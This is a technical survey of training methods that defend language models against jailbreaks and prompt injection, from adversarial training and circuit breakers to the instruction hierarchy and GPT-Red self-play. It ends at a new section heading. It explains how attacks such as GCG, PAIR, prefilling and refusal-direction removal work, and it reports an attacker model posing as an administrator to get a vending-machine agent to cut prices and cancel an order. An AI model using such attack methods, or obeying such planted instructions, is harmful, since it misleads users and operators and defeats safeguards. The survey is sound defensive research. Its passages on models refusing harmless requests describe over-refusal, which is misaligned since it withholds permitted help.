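*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used set of harmful requests for testing models and a defence called R2D2. R2D2 uses GCG, the attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a request, but GCG is slow. It took 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to produce one such string for a model with 7 billion weights.

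R2D2 saves time by reusing its strings. The program keeps a pool of 180 hostile prompts, each paired with the harmful reply it is meant to produce. At every training step it picks eight of them, improves their strings with five steps of GCG against the current model, and then adjusts the model's weights. Every 50 steps it resets a fifth of the pool, to keep the strings varied. The loss has three parts:

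$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\big(1 - f_\theta(t \mid x)\big) \;-\; \log f_\theta(r \mid x) \;+\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

Here $f_\theta(t \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives the harmful reply $t$ to the hostile prompt $x$, and $r$ is a fixed refusal. The first part trains the model to make the harmful reply less likely. Its value is 2.3 when that reply has a probability of 0.9, and only 0.1 when the probability is 0.1. The second part trains the model to make the refusal more likely. The third is ordinary training to imitate harmless conversations, which keeps the model from refusing everything.

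Mazeika and colleagues trained for 500 steps, which took 16 hours on eight A100s (128 processor-hours). Writing eight new strings from scratch at each step would alone have taken about 1,330 processor-hours.

### Searching over numbers instead of words

GCG is slow because it can only change text by whole tokens. The gradient estimates how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each number inside the model, but replacing a token is a much larger change, and the gradient predicts its effect poorly. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements, then runs the model on hundreds of them to find the best. Its five steps in R2D2 take 2,565 forward passes, in which the model processes an input, and 5 backward passes, which compute gradients.

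A language model begins by turning each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, change the embeddings directly. If $\delta$ is the change so far and $\hat{y}$ the harmful reply, each step of the search is

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x + \delta)\big)$$

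At each step, the program moves every number a small distance $\eta$ in whichever direction makes the harmful reply more likely. It doesn't need to try out candidates, because the gradient predicts the effect of small changes well. Ten steps take 10 forward and 10 backward passes, so finding a disturbance takes 20 passes instead of 2,570. The program also keeps the total change to each token's embedding within a limit $\epsilon$, set at 5% to 10% of the typical size of an embedding.

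Their first method, continuous adversarial training or CAT, then adjusts the weights to lower this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}} \; + \; \underbrace{\log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}} \; \underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)}_{\text{usefulness}}$$

The refusal $y$ is always the same short apology, and $(x_u, y_u)$ is a harmless request with a good answer. The away term has no lower bound. Cutting the probability of the harmful reply from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the loss as much as cutting it from certainty to one in a thousand, so training could keep lowering the loss long after the model had become safe. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore weaken the toward and away terms past a set threshold. They also tried the away term from R2D2, which levels off by itself, but could not find a version that was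 both robust and useful.

Their second method, CAPO, needs no harmless conversations. It measures how far training has shifted the model's preference from the harmful reply to the refusal, compared with a copy of the original model that sees the undisturbed request. Call this shift $h$, measured in logarithms. The loss is

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.25$, the target is a shift of 2, and a shift of 3 is penalised as much as a shift of 1. This penalty for overshooting keeps the model closer to the original. A smaller $\beta$ sets a larger target, and in tests on Gemma, a small model from Google, it made the model more robust but less useful.

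Searching over numbers finds inputs that almost never match any text, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens fills only 32,000 points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some of the training therefore teaches the model to resist inputs that no customer could type, which may make the model less useful. In the same tests on Gemma, raising $\epsilon$ also made the model more robust and less useful.

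The set of disturbances also leaves out the attacks that people use. It contains small shifts to the tokens already in the request, whereas GCG adds new tokens and a role-play rewrites the whole prompt. So even a perfect defence against the set would not guarantee protection against either attack. Xhonneux and colleagues treat this as an open question and test whether robustness to continuous changes carries over to text.

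### Disturbing the hidden layers

Latent adversarial training, or LAT, moves the disturbance further into the model. Casper and colleagues split the model at one of its layers into a first part $f$, which turns the text into activations, and a second part $g$, which turns the activations into an output. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

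This is the usual formula for adversarial training, except that $\delta_i$ now changes the activations. Casper and colleagues note that some of the resulting states could not come from any real input. They see this as an advantage because the wider set may include states that unforeseen inputs would cause. But LAT was harder to set up than training on perturbed inputs, because its results depended on which layer they chose and they had no principled way to choose $\epsilon$.

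This first version searches for any change that makes the right reply less likely. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead search for changes that make one particular harmful reply more likely. They disturb four layers spaced through the model at the same time, but only at the positions of the user's request. For their main tests against jailbreaks, they combined this with disturbed embeddings and with toward and away losses. They also apply LAT to backdoors whose trigger the developer doesn't know.

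In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) replace the search with a disturbance they can calculate. Arditi and colleagues had found that removing a single direction, the refusal direction, from a model's activations stops the model refusing. Yu and colleagues asked whether successful jailbreaks have the same effect on activations. They tested three models against four kinds of attack, including GCG, handwritten jailbreaks and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request. In every case the attack moved the model's activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they restored the activations along that direction but left the hostile prompt in place, most of the attacks stopped working.

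This is the best evidence that different attacks share a mechanism, and so that one kind of training could counter many of them. Their method, ReFAT, trains the model to refuse even when the direction is missing:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p \log f_\theta(y \mid x, H - R) \;-\; (1-p)\log f_\theta(y \mid x, H) \;-\; \log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

$H$ is the model's activations on a harmful request, and $H - R$ is the same activations with the refusal direction removed. The program removes this direction with probability $p$. Because training changes the direction, the program recalculates it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

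Yu and colleagues also argue, on weaker evidence, that removing the refusal direction comes close to the worst possible disturbance. They compared the refusal direction with 99 random ones and found that it was close to the most damaging in the last few layers. But a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions usually does little, so a proper search might well find a worse disturbance.

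### Rerouting the states that lead to harm

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, present their method as an alternative to adversarial training because it uses no attacks. They also hope to cover unforeseen attacks, but by targeting the internal states the model has to pass through to write a harmful answer, whatever the prompt. If training makes those states useless for writing that answer, the attacker's choice of prompt should not matter.

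The training uses two sets of text. One contains harmful replies, and the other contains ordinary conversations along with borderline requests that a model should answer. Llama-3, an open model from Meta, would normally refuse the harmful requests and never reach the harmful states, so Zou and colleagues removed the requests and kept only the replies. For a harmful text $x_s$ and an ordinary text $x_r$, the two losses are

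$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\big(0,\; \cos(a_0(x_s),\, a(x_s))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \big\| a_0(x_r) - a(x_r) \big\|_2$$

where $a_0$ gives the activations of the original model and $a$ those of the model in training. The first loss is zero once the new activations are at right angles to the old ones. If the original activation was $(3, 4)$, then $(4, -3)$ gives a loss of 0, while $(6, 8)$ points the same way as before and gives the maximum of 1. The second loss keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. At the start of training all the weight is on the first loss, and by the end the two count equally.

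A model with circuit breakers may begin a harmful answer and then break down into incoherent text instead of refusing. The method also depends on the content being harmful in itself. Zou and colleagues limit their claims to material that a model should never produce, and to single-turn conversations. If a publisher plants an instruction to recommend its own titles, the bookshop assistant's reply is an ordinary recommendation, so there is no harmful state to reroute.

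### Costs and a comparison on one model

Yu and colleagues compared several of these methods on Llama-3-8B, using 400 harmful requests and averaging the verdicts of three judge models. The last column gives the success rate of an attack that requires access to the model's internals and removes the refusal direction while the model is running.

| Training | Forward / backward passes per example | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction removed |
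|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 / 0 | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 1 / 1 | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% |
| R2D2 | 2,566 / 6 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| CAT | 11 / 11 | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% |
| LAT | 11 / 11 | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% |
| ReFAT | 1.5 / 1 | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% |

CAT and LAT reduced the success rate of GCG by more than half without training on any hostile strings, and did better than R2D2, which trained on thousands. At least on this model, training against numerical disturbances also protected against text attacks. But the last column is evidence against more general protection. LAT trains against the worst disturbances of the activations that its search can find, yet removing one direction from those activations still worked on 45% of requests. Only ReFAT, which trains on exactly that disturbance, substantially reduced the rate.

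The savings in computing are large, but their size depends on how researchers count. Xhonneux and colleagues report that training with R2D2 takes 299 times as much computing as their own method, CAPO. That figure compares 165.6 million passes with 552,960, and assumes that R2D2 runs for 2,000 steps. Mazeika and colleagues used 500, which would bring the ratio down to about 75. Sheshadri and colleagues report that their combined method takes 9 times as much computing as ordinary refusal training, and that R2D2 takes 6,558 times as much. In processor-hours, however, R2D2 used only about 36 times as much as their method, probably because a processor can run many of GCG's candidate strings together. Training circuit breakers took 150 steps, or 20 minutes on one A100.

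### A theory of why disturbed embeddings help

The case for continuous training rested on experiments until April 2026, when Fu and Wang published *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, the first mathematical account of why it might protect against attacks made of text. They study a much simpler system than a chat model. Each prompt contains $N$ examples, each a point $x_i$ with a label $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, followed by a new point whose label the model must predict. The weights $w$ differ from prompt to prompt, so the model has to work out the rule from the examples. For instance, given 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, it should answer 12 for the point 4.

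The model is a single simplified attention layer, preceded by a matrix $W$ that turns each point into an embedding. In training, an adversary shifts the embedding of every example by up to $\epsilon$ to make the prediction as wrong as possible. In the test, the adversary shifts the last $M$ examples themselves, instead of their embeddings, by up to $\rho$ each. This represents a hostile string at the end of a prompt.

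Fu and Wang could not solve this training problem exactly, so they solved a related one whose loss is always at least as large. For the resulting model they prove that the expected error $R$ under the worst such attack satisfies

$$R \;\le\; \mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + \mathcal{O}(1)$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. A larger $\epsilon$ in training increases the denominator and so lowers the bound. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is 1 and nothing else changes, raising $\epsilon$ from 0 to 2 divides the first term by 17. Disturbing the embeddings during training thus limits the damage an attacker can do through the input.

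This is at best suggestive as an explanation of real models. The second term does not shrink as $\epsilon$ grows, and lowering the upper bound on the error doesn't prove that the error itself falls. The singular values belong to the trained matrix, so changing $\epsilon$ may change them too. Most importantly, the attacker in the theory can shift a point by any small amount, whereas GCG has to choose whole tokens. The proof connects two levels of one continuous system, so extending it to tokens is still an analogy.

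The bound does suggest making the singular values more equal. With a very small $\epsilon$ and singular values of 2 and 1, the sum of their fourth powers divided by the smallest fourth power is 17. If both values are 1.5, it is 2. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty to CAT's loss, proportional to $\sum_i (\sigma_i - \bar\sigma)^2$, where $\bar\sigma$ is the average singular value. They tested the new version on six models against six attacks, with 100 harmful requests and five tries for each hostile prompt. The table gives their results for PAIR and how often a judge model preferred each model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

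| Model | Preferred: original | CAT | CAT + penalty | PAIR success: original | CAT | CAT + penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% | 64.4% | 7.8% | 16.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% | 56.0% | 12.2% | 16.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% | 24.2% | 13.4% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% | 46.2% | 15.2% | 13.6% |
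| Gemma-2B | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% | 21.0% | 4.4% | 3.6% |

CAT made PAIR much less successful on all six models, though its training included no reworded requests. It also made every model less helpful, and Mistral-7B far less helpful. Adding the penalty made Vicuna and Mistral more helpful but easier to attack with PAIR, and made the other four models harder to attack but less helpful. Fu and Wang argue that the trade-off was favourable overall. It clearly was for Llama-2, which lost under 2 points of helpfulness while PAIR's success rate fell by almost 9 points, but Llama-3.1 lost 16 points of helpfulness while PAIR's success rate fell by only about 1.

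It is also unclear how much of this the penalty caused. The version with the penalty gave the safety part of the loss a fifth of the weight it had in plain CAT, which could by itself change the balance between safety and helpfulness. When Fu and Wang varied the strength of the penalty on two models, the results changed little and showed no consistent trend.

### What the papers claimed about unseen attacks

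Papers from 2024 made strong claims about attacks not used in training, which later sections test. Mazeika and colleagues wrote that adversarial training "can confer broad robustness". Every attack they tried succeeded less often against a model trained with R2D2 than against a similar model without it. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% against the chat version of Llama 2 7B. But they found smaller gains against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, and suggested that training might need to include several different attacks. *MixAT* later did this by adding some text attacks to continuous training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT's running time as comparable to CAT's.

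Xhonneux and colleagues claimed that robustness to continuous changes can extend to text attacks. In a useful control, the same training on Gemma without the continuous changes did not improve robustness. On Zephyr-7B, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time after CAT and 40% after R2D2. Phi-3-Mini, a small model from Microsoft, withstood every attack in their main tests after training with CAPO. But these tests used only 40 requests, and an attack with a true success rate of 7% would fail on all 40 about one time in twenty. When the same model was trained with CAT instead, PAIR still often worked.

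Sheshadri and colleagues reported low attack success rates in six kinds of test, but part of the improvement came from refusal training alone. On Llama-3-8B, prefilling the start of the reply succeeded 48.8% of the time before training, 13.5% after refusal training with toward and away losses, and 6.8% when the disturbances were added. For the GCG attack, the rates were 19.7%, 3.9% and 0.9%. The disturbances made the most difference against the PAIR attack, whose success rate rose from 8.9% to 14.3% after refusal training alone but fell to 3.3% with the disturbances. The researchers still jailbroke the finished model by hand.

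Zou and colleagues made the boldest claim, calling circuit breakers "attack-agnostic". Across ten tests, nine of them attacks, circuit breakers cut the average success rate from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B. R2D2, a Mistral model trained against the GCG attack, averaged 31.7%. It did slightly better than circuit breakers against GCG but much worse against prefilling, which succeeded 46.9% of the time compared with 4.9% for circuit breakers. Most of these attacks were already known and had not been built to defeat circuit breakers. Researchers later broke the defence with attacks designed for that purpose.

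The same papers also contain evidence that worst-case training can leave a model vulnerable to simple changes in its input. Xhonneux and colleagues found that their own models and the R2D2 model had partly learned to react to grammar. Nearly all the training requests were commands. The R2D2 model refused a command to tell a story but answered a harmful request phrased as a polite question. Yu and colleagues found that some GCG strings still worked on ReFAT by getting the model to use Italian or casual slang, which are very different from the standard English they had used to calculate the refusal direction. In an image recognition experiment, Casper and colleagues found that training on one family of disturbances usually made the model more vulnerable to others.

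Circuit breakers need no examples of attacks, but they do need examples that cover the harms a developer wants to prevent. Zou and colleagues trained a separate version on each of six categories of harm and tested every version on all six. Each version protected strongly against the category it was trained on. Its protection against the other categories depended largely on how similar they were to that one, and training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime.

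## The view that a model can be taught one general policy

Adversarial training and circuit breakers both depend on examples of what a developer wants to prevent. Researchers at OpenAI have instead tried to teach models a policy for deciding whose instructions to follow and how to apply written rules to a request. If many attacks break the same policy, a model that follows it reliably should resist them all, including ones not yet invented.

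### Ranking the sources of instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, argue that prompt injections, jailbreaks and attempts to extract a system prompt have a common cause, which is that language models often gave a stranger's text the same weight as the developer's instructions. Wallace and colleagues compare this to a computer on which every program runs with full administrator rights. Operating systems solved that problem by giving programs different privileges, and the researchers propose doing the same for messages. The system message ranks highest, followed by the user's messages and then the output of tools such as a web search.

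A model that ignored everyone except the developer would be useless, so training has to cover both harmless and hostile instructions. If a customer asks the bookshop assistant to answer in Spanish, it should comply, because nothing in the shop's instructions forbids it. If an instruction conflicts with a higher-ranking one, the model should respond as though it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction, or refuse if it can't continue.

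Wallace and colleagues made harmless examples by splitting requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into separate instructions and placing these in messages of different rank. The model learned to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For the hostile examples, they had language models write attacks and trained the model to answer as if the attack were absent. They treated every instruction on a web page as hostile. StruQ, by contrast, is a narrower defence that trains a model to ignore all instructions in the user's input.

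They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data and compared it with a version trained the same way but without the hierarchy examples. Resistance to system prompt extraction improved by 63%. To test generalisation, they had left jailbreaks, attempts to extract passwords, and injections through tools other than a browser out of the training data. Resistance to these also improved, by over 30% for jailbreaks.

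The ranking alone cannot explain the gain on jailbreaks. In that test the researchers put the jailbreak text in the system message, so a model that simply obeyed the highest-ranking source would have had reason to follow it. The model may have become warier of anything that looked like an attack. The over-refusal tests fit that explanation, because the model refused harmless requests written to resemble jailbreaks more often than the comparison version did.

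### Teaching a model the text of its rules

A ranking of sources doesn't determine what a model should refuse when no instructions conflict. Melody Guan and colleagues developed deliberative alignment to address this. Their method, described in OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), teaches a model the text of a company's policies and trains it to reason about them before it answers. In ordinary safety fine-tuning, the policies guide whoever labels the training examples, and the model has to infer the rules from the labels.

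The developer starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It puts the relevant policy in the system prompt, adds a request, and has the model write its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out poor results. The developer then deletes the policy from the prompts of the remaining examples and fine-tunes the model on them, so the model learns to recall the policy without being shown it. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that the second model judges to follow the policy.

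OpenAI illustrates the result with a request written in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher. In its reasoning, the model o1 decodes the request, identifies it as asking for help evading the police, goes through the policy and refuses. Wei and colleagues had warned that each new ability, such as reading a code, gives attackers another way to attack a model. In this example, decoding helps the defence because the model applies its policy to the decoded text.

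OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests, and that the training generalised well to unfamiliar situations. Yet o1-preview, an earlier version that also reasons before answering, still answered most of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense requests, although some of those requests may fall in a grey area of the policy.

### A precise rule and tasks that a program can grade

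Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, turned the instruction hierarchy into an exact rule and a set of training tasks. They rank four sources: the system message from the model's provider, the developer, the user, and tools. Let $P_0$ be the set of all possible replies and $A_i$ the set of replies that source $i$ would accept. Working down from the highest rank, the model keeps a set $P_i$ of permitted replies:

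$$P_i = P_{i-1} \cap A_i, \quad \text{unless that leaves no reply at all, in which case } P_i = P_{i-1}$$

Each instruction narrows the set of permitted replies, unless that would leave none, in which case it has no effect. Suppose the bookshop assistant has four possible replies, in English or French, with or without the novel's ending. The shop forbids endings, which leaves two replies. The customer asks for French, which leaves one. The model then reads a line planted in a review, which is an instruction to include the ending. The remaining reply doesn't include it, so the model ignores the line and answers in French without the ending.

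The rule applies only when instructions conflict. If the planted line is an instruction to recommend the publisher's own titles, and the customer has only asked for a good detective novel, the two instructions are compatible. A model following the rule literally would obey the review, unless the shop or the customer had asked for impartial advice. Stopping this injection requires a further rule that text from tools has no authority of its own, which is how Wallace and colleagues treated web pages in 2024.

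OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) explains why training on such conflicts is difficult. A model may rank the instructions correctly but still fail because the task is too hard. It can also earn high scores by refusing everything. And a judge model may score replies wrongly. In one example from Guo and colleagues, the system message allowed only three lower-case labels, and a lower-ranking message asked for a capital letter. The model correctly kept to lower case, but the judge declared the attacker the winner.

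Guo and colleagues therefore chose simple tasks that a short Python program can grade. A higher-ranking message might tell the model to keep a PIN secret, use a particular data format or include the word "kiwi". Some tasks combine two to six such rules, and in others the model must pick an item out of a message and report it in a strict format.

Another group of tasks penalises over-refusal. For instance, the system message contains a secret PIN, and the user asks for a made-up PIN for testing. An attacking model rewrites this harmless request to look forbidden, and the trained model fails if it refuses. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score on over-refusal tests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness in the safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

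In each task, the lower-ranking message starts out blank. During training, an attacking model without safety guardrails proposes a message, tests it on the current version of the model being trained, receives the result of the program's check on the reply, and revises the message, up to a fixed number of tries. The final message becomes a training prompt, and reinforcement learning makes replies that pass the check more likely. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder because it tests them on an improving model. This is adversarial training that searches through ordinary text instead of using numerical disturbances.

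The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini in this way. The table shows how often the model behaved correctly before and after.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Human testers who adapt their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Conflicts between system and user | 84% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| Prompt injection, OpenAI's fixed internal set | 44% | 100% |
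| Prompt injection, the public CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |

The two injection results differ too much for either to give a reliable estimate of the general gain. The result with human testers is stronger evidence, because the 127 paid testers could revise their attacks after each failure. For most combinations of model and task type, successful testers shared a $510 bounty. They made about 52 attempts per task against the trained model, compared with 33 against the untrained one, and still succeeded less often. But they attacked the same 19 types of task that the model had trained on, so the result shows resistance to new wordings of familiar conflicts. Guo and colleagues also trained a new attacking model against the finished defender, and the attacker's success rate rose throughout its training. The defender's chat quality also fell slightly as a result of its own training.

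### A safety gain without jailbreak training

Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks out of the training tasks because no simple program can check whether an answer is harmful. Even so, training on PINs and data formats made the model safer on subjects such as crime and harassment, and its rate of unsafe behaviour on a set of difficult conversations fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The model did not become less helpful in these tests.

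How much this shows about transfer depends on the test's set-up. The researchers put a written safety policy in the system prompt, which turned each harmful request into the kind of conflict between high-ranking and low-ranking messages that the model had practised resolving. The original GPT-5-Mini was less safe with the same policy in its prompt, so the training did make a difference. But the trained model had also been through OpenAI's usual safety training, and may simply have become better at acting on what it could already recognise as harmful.

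The conversations also resembled difficult cases from ordinary ChatGPT use, and were not jailbreaks optimised against this model. The experiment therefore supports a limited form of the general-policy view, that learning to defer to higher-ranking text can serve several purposes if the developer writes each one down. A company that controls its own system prompt can include such a policy there, but someone who runs a downloaded model can leave it out.

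The hierarchy also relies on the surrounding software to label each message correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training gives text with a high-ranking label more influence, so it helps an attacker whose text gets such a label. Real products may also need more than four ranks. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes five levels and a loss that reflects how serious each violation is.

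### Training the attacker as well

The attacker in *IH-Challenge* could revise its messages but never learned from one task to the next. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) trained the attacker too, using self-play, in which an attacking model and a group of defending models learn from repeated contests with one another.

A contest over prompt injection starts with an ordinary task, such as answering a question from search results. The program picks a place where an outsider could plausibly write, perhaps one search result or the body of an email, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to send private data elsewhere. The attacker tries drafts on the defender and submits its best one. Automatic checks reject attacks that change anything outside that place, and the attacker gets no reward for them. The defender encounters a valid attack in the middle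 of the task. The attacker is rewarded if it achieves its goal, and the defender is rewarded for resisting and finishing the task. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

Rewarding the defender for finishing the task discourages it from refusing every input that looks suspicious. Using several defenders keeps the attacks varied. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. With nine defenders, it found attacks suited to each, many of which did not work on the others. In a smaller controlled experiment, defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust, and did so faster, than defenders trained against a fixed one.

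OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and trained it with roughly as much compute as it used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. The finished attacker wrote injections for the training of GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had supplied attacks for several previous models.

### What the GPT-Red figures measure

GPT-Red is a very capable attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a recreation of a 2025 contest in indirect prompt injection, with scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-5.1 is an older model whose training included no attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors. The researchers caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

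GPT-Red also attacked a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, sell a newly ordered item worth over $100 for 50 cents as well, and cancel another customer's order.

Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing this figure with the 84% would greatly exaggerate the improvement, because the 0.05% is a share of attempts and the 84% is a share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked. Indirect injections remain more effective. In OpenAI's tests, their success rates were 3.77% against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% against its sister models Terra and Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection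 Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 3.77% chance each time would have about a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. Repeated attacks on one scenario are not independent, so the real figure may be quite different.

The 0.05% figure also measures resistance to the attacker that wrote the training attacks, so it is weaker evidence of resistance to others. In harder tests of generalisation, Wallace and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept whole datasets, and all coding tasks for agents, out of the robustness training. On these tests the model's robustness rose to between just over 50% and 89%. Errors in grading account for some of the remaining failures, but protection was clearly less complete than one would expect from the 0.05% figure.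 GPT-5.6 did withstand every human-written attack from the 2025 contest, though the contestants had written those for older models.

GPT-Red discovered an attack that ranking messages by source did not prevent. An early version wrote text in the style of the target's own reasoning, and the target treated it as its own even when the message was correctly labelled. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. Training largely fixed the problem once OpenAI knew of the attack, and the success rate was less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

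Nearly all of these results concern prompt injection. GPT-Red's training included jailbreaks, but the researchers say it was trained less on jailbreaks, long conversations and images than on text injections. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the versions released in ChatGPT that August, found that they performed about as well as recent predecessors against multi-turn jailbreaks. That test ran without the filters OpenAI uses in production.

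If training against injections had taught the model to resist manipulation in general, the model would probably also have improved somewhat on jailbreaks. The August result shows no improvement, but it is not a clean test because it covers different versions from those in the GPT-Red study, at their lowest reasoning setting, and OpenAI calls the evaluation directional. The later GPT-6 Astra did improve greatly on jailbreaks about cyberattacks.

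### Longer reasoning as a defence

Deliberative alignment assumes that a model applies its policies better when it reasons first. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this by varying how long OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, worked on each prompt. They did not train the models against the attacks.

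Longer reasoning helped most when the right answer was unambiguous. In some tests an attacker tried to make the model answer "42" to an arithmetic problem, and in others a web page contained planted instructions to output a particular word. In most of these tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. But with harmful requests, an attacking model that kept rewording its question succeeded within a few attempts, no matter how long the target reasoned.

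Zaremba and colleagues attribute this difference to unclear policies. Attackers often start by removing any sign of bad intent from a request, and the policy may then permit an answer that the judge model counts as harmful. They found the same ambiguity in past-tense requests. They compare the model to a judge in court, who applies a clear law more reliably when given more time but cannot use that time to fix a vague one. By their account, reasoning helps a model apply a rule to an unfamiliar case but does not supply the rule or the ability to tell instructions from data.

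Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. On average, they needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, 15.6 to 16.8 at the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers tried 80 prompts that had succeeded at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. More reasoning made attacks harder but did not stop a persistent person. An attacker can also try to make a model reason less, and o1-mini was much more vulnerable to this than o1-preview.

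Open models show a similar pattern. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 of them with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of planted instructions at the highest limit, up from 35% at the lowest, but Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every limit. The prompts in the test with planted instructions explicitly told the models to ignore other instructions, so reasoning again helped them apply a clear rule they already had.

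Wu and colleagues also found a way in which longer reasoning can hurt. If attackers can read the reasoning, every extra token is another chance to reveal something. Suppose each token has a probability of at least $p$ of giving away a secret. Then the chance that $L$ tokens reveal it is at least

$$1 - (1-p)^L$$

With $p$ at one in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In the injection test, R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning stayed free of unwanted content in about 90% of cases when it was short, but in fewer than 20% when it was long. These figures exclude the final answer. A password in visible reasoning is a leak, but a planted instruction that appears there may do no harm if the model does not follow it. Hiding the reasoning does not remove the risk for agents that use tools while they reason, because an action can take effect before the final answer.

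Later work suggests that longer reasoning can help a model handle harmful requests when the harm is hard to recognise. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), the harmful aim is spread over several pieces of text that the model has to put together. In one test, the share of safe replies rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 91% at medium and 92% at high. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that, in models that process images and text, extra reasoning improves robustness most when adversarial training has already made the model robust. This suggests that reasoning is a poor substitute for such training.

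*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) says it is unclear whether longer reasoning helps a model resist attacks or attacks steer the reasoning from early on. It cites an earlier finding that many poorly aligned reasoning models correctly identify harmful prompts and keep a strong internal tendency to refuse, but lose that tendency just before they answer.

*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much of the variation in outcomes is already settled when an agent reads a prompt injection. Switching reasoning on lowered that share by 0.24, with an uncertainty range of 0.09 to 0.46, because part of the decision was instead made during the reasoning. The agent discussed the injection early in its reasoning in most of the runs where it obeyed and in nearly half of those where it resisted, so an early mention is a poor sign that the agent will resist.

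## The view that each kind of attack needs its own defence, in layers

Other researchers doubt that any one trained model will withstand every attack. They build defences against particular attacks, put several of them around the same model, and repair them when someone finds a way through. They reason that different attacks call for different responses. A model should refuse a jailbreak, but when it reads a planted instruction, it should carry on with the user's task.

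### Separate channels for instructions and data

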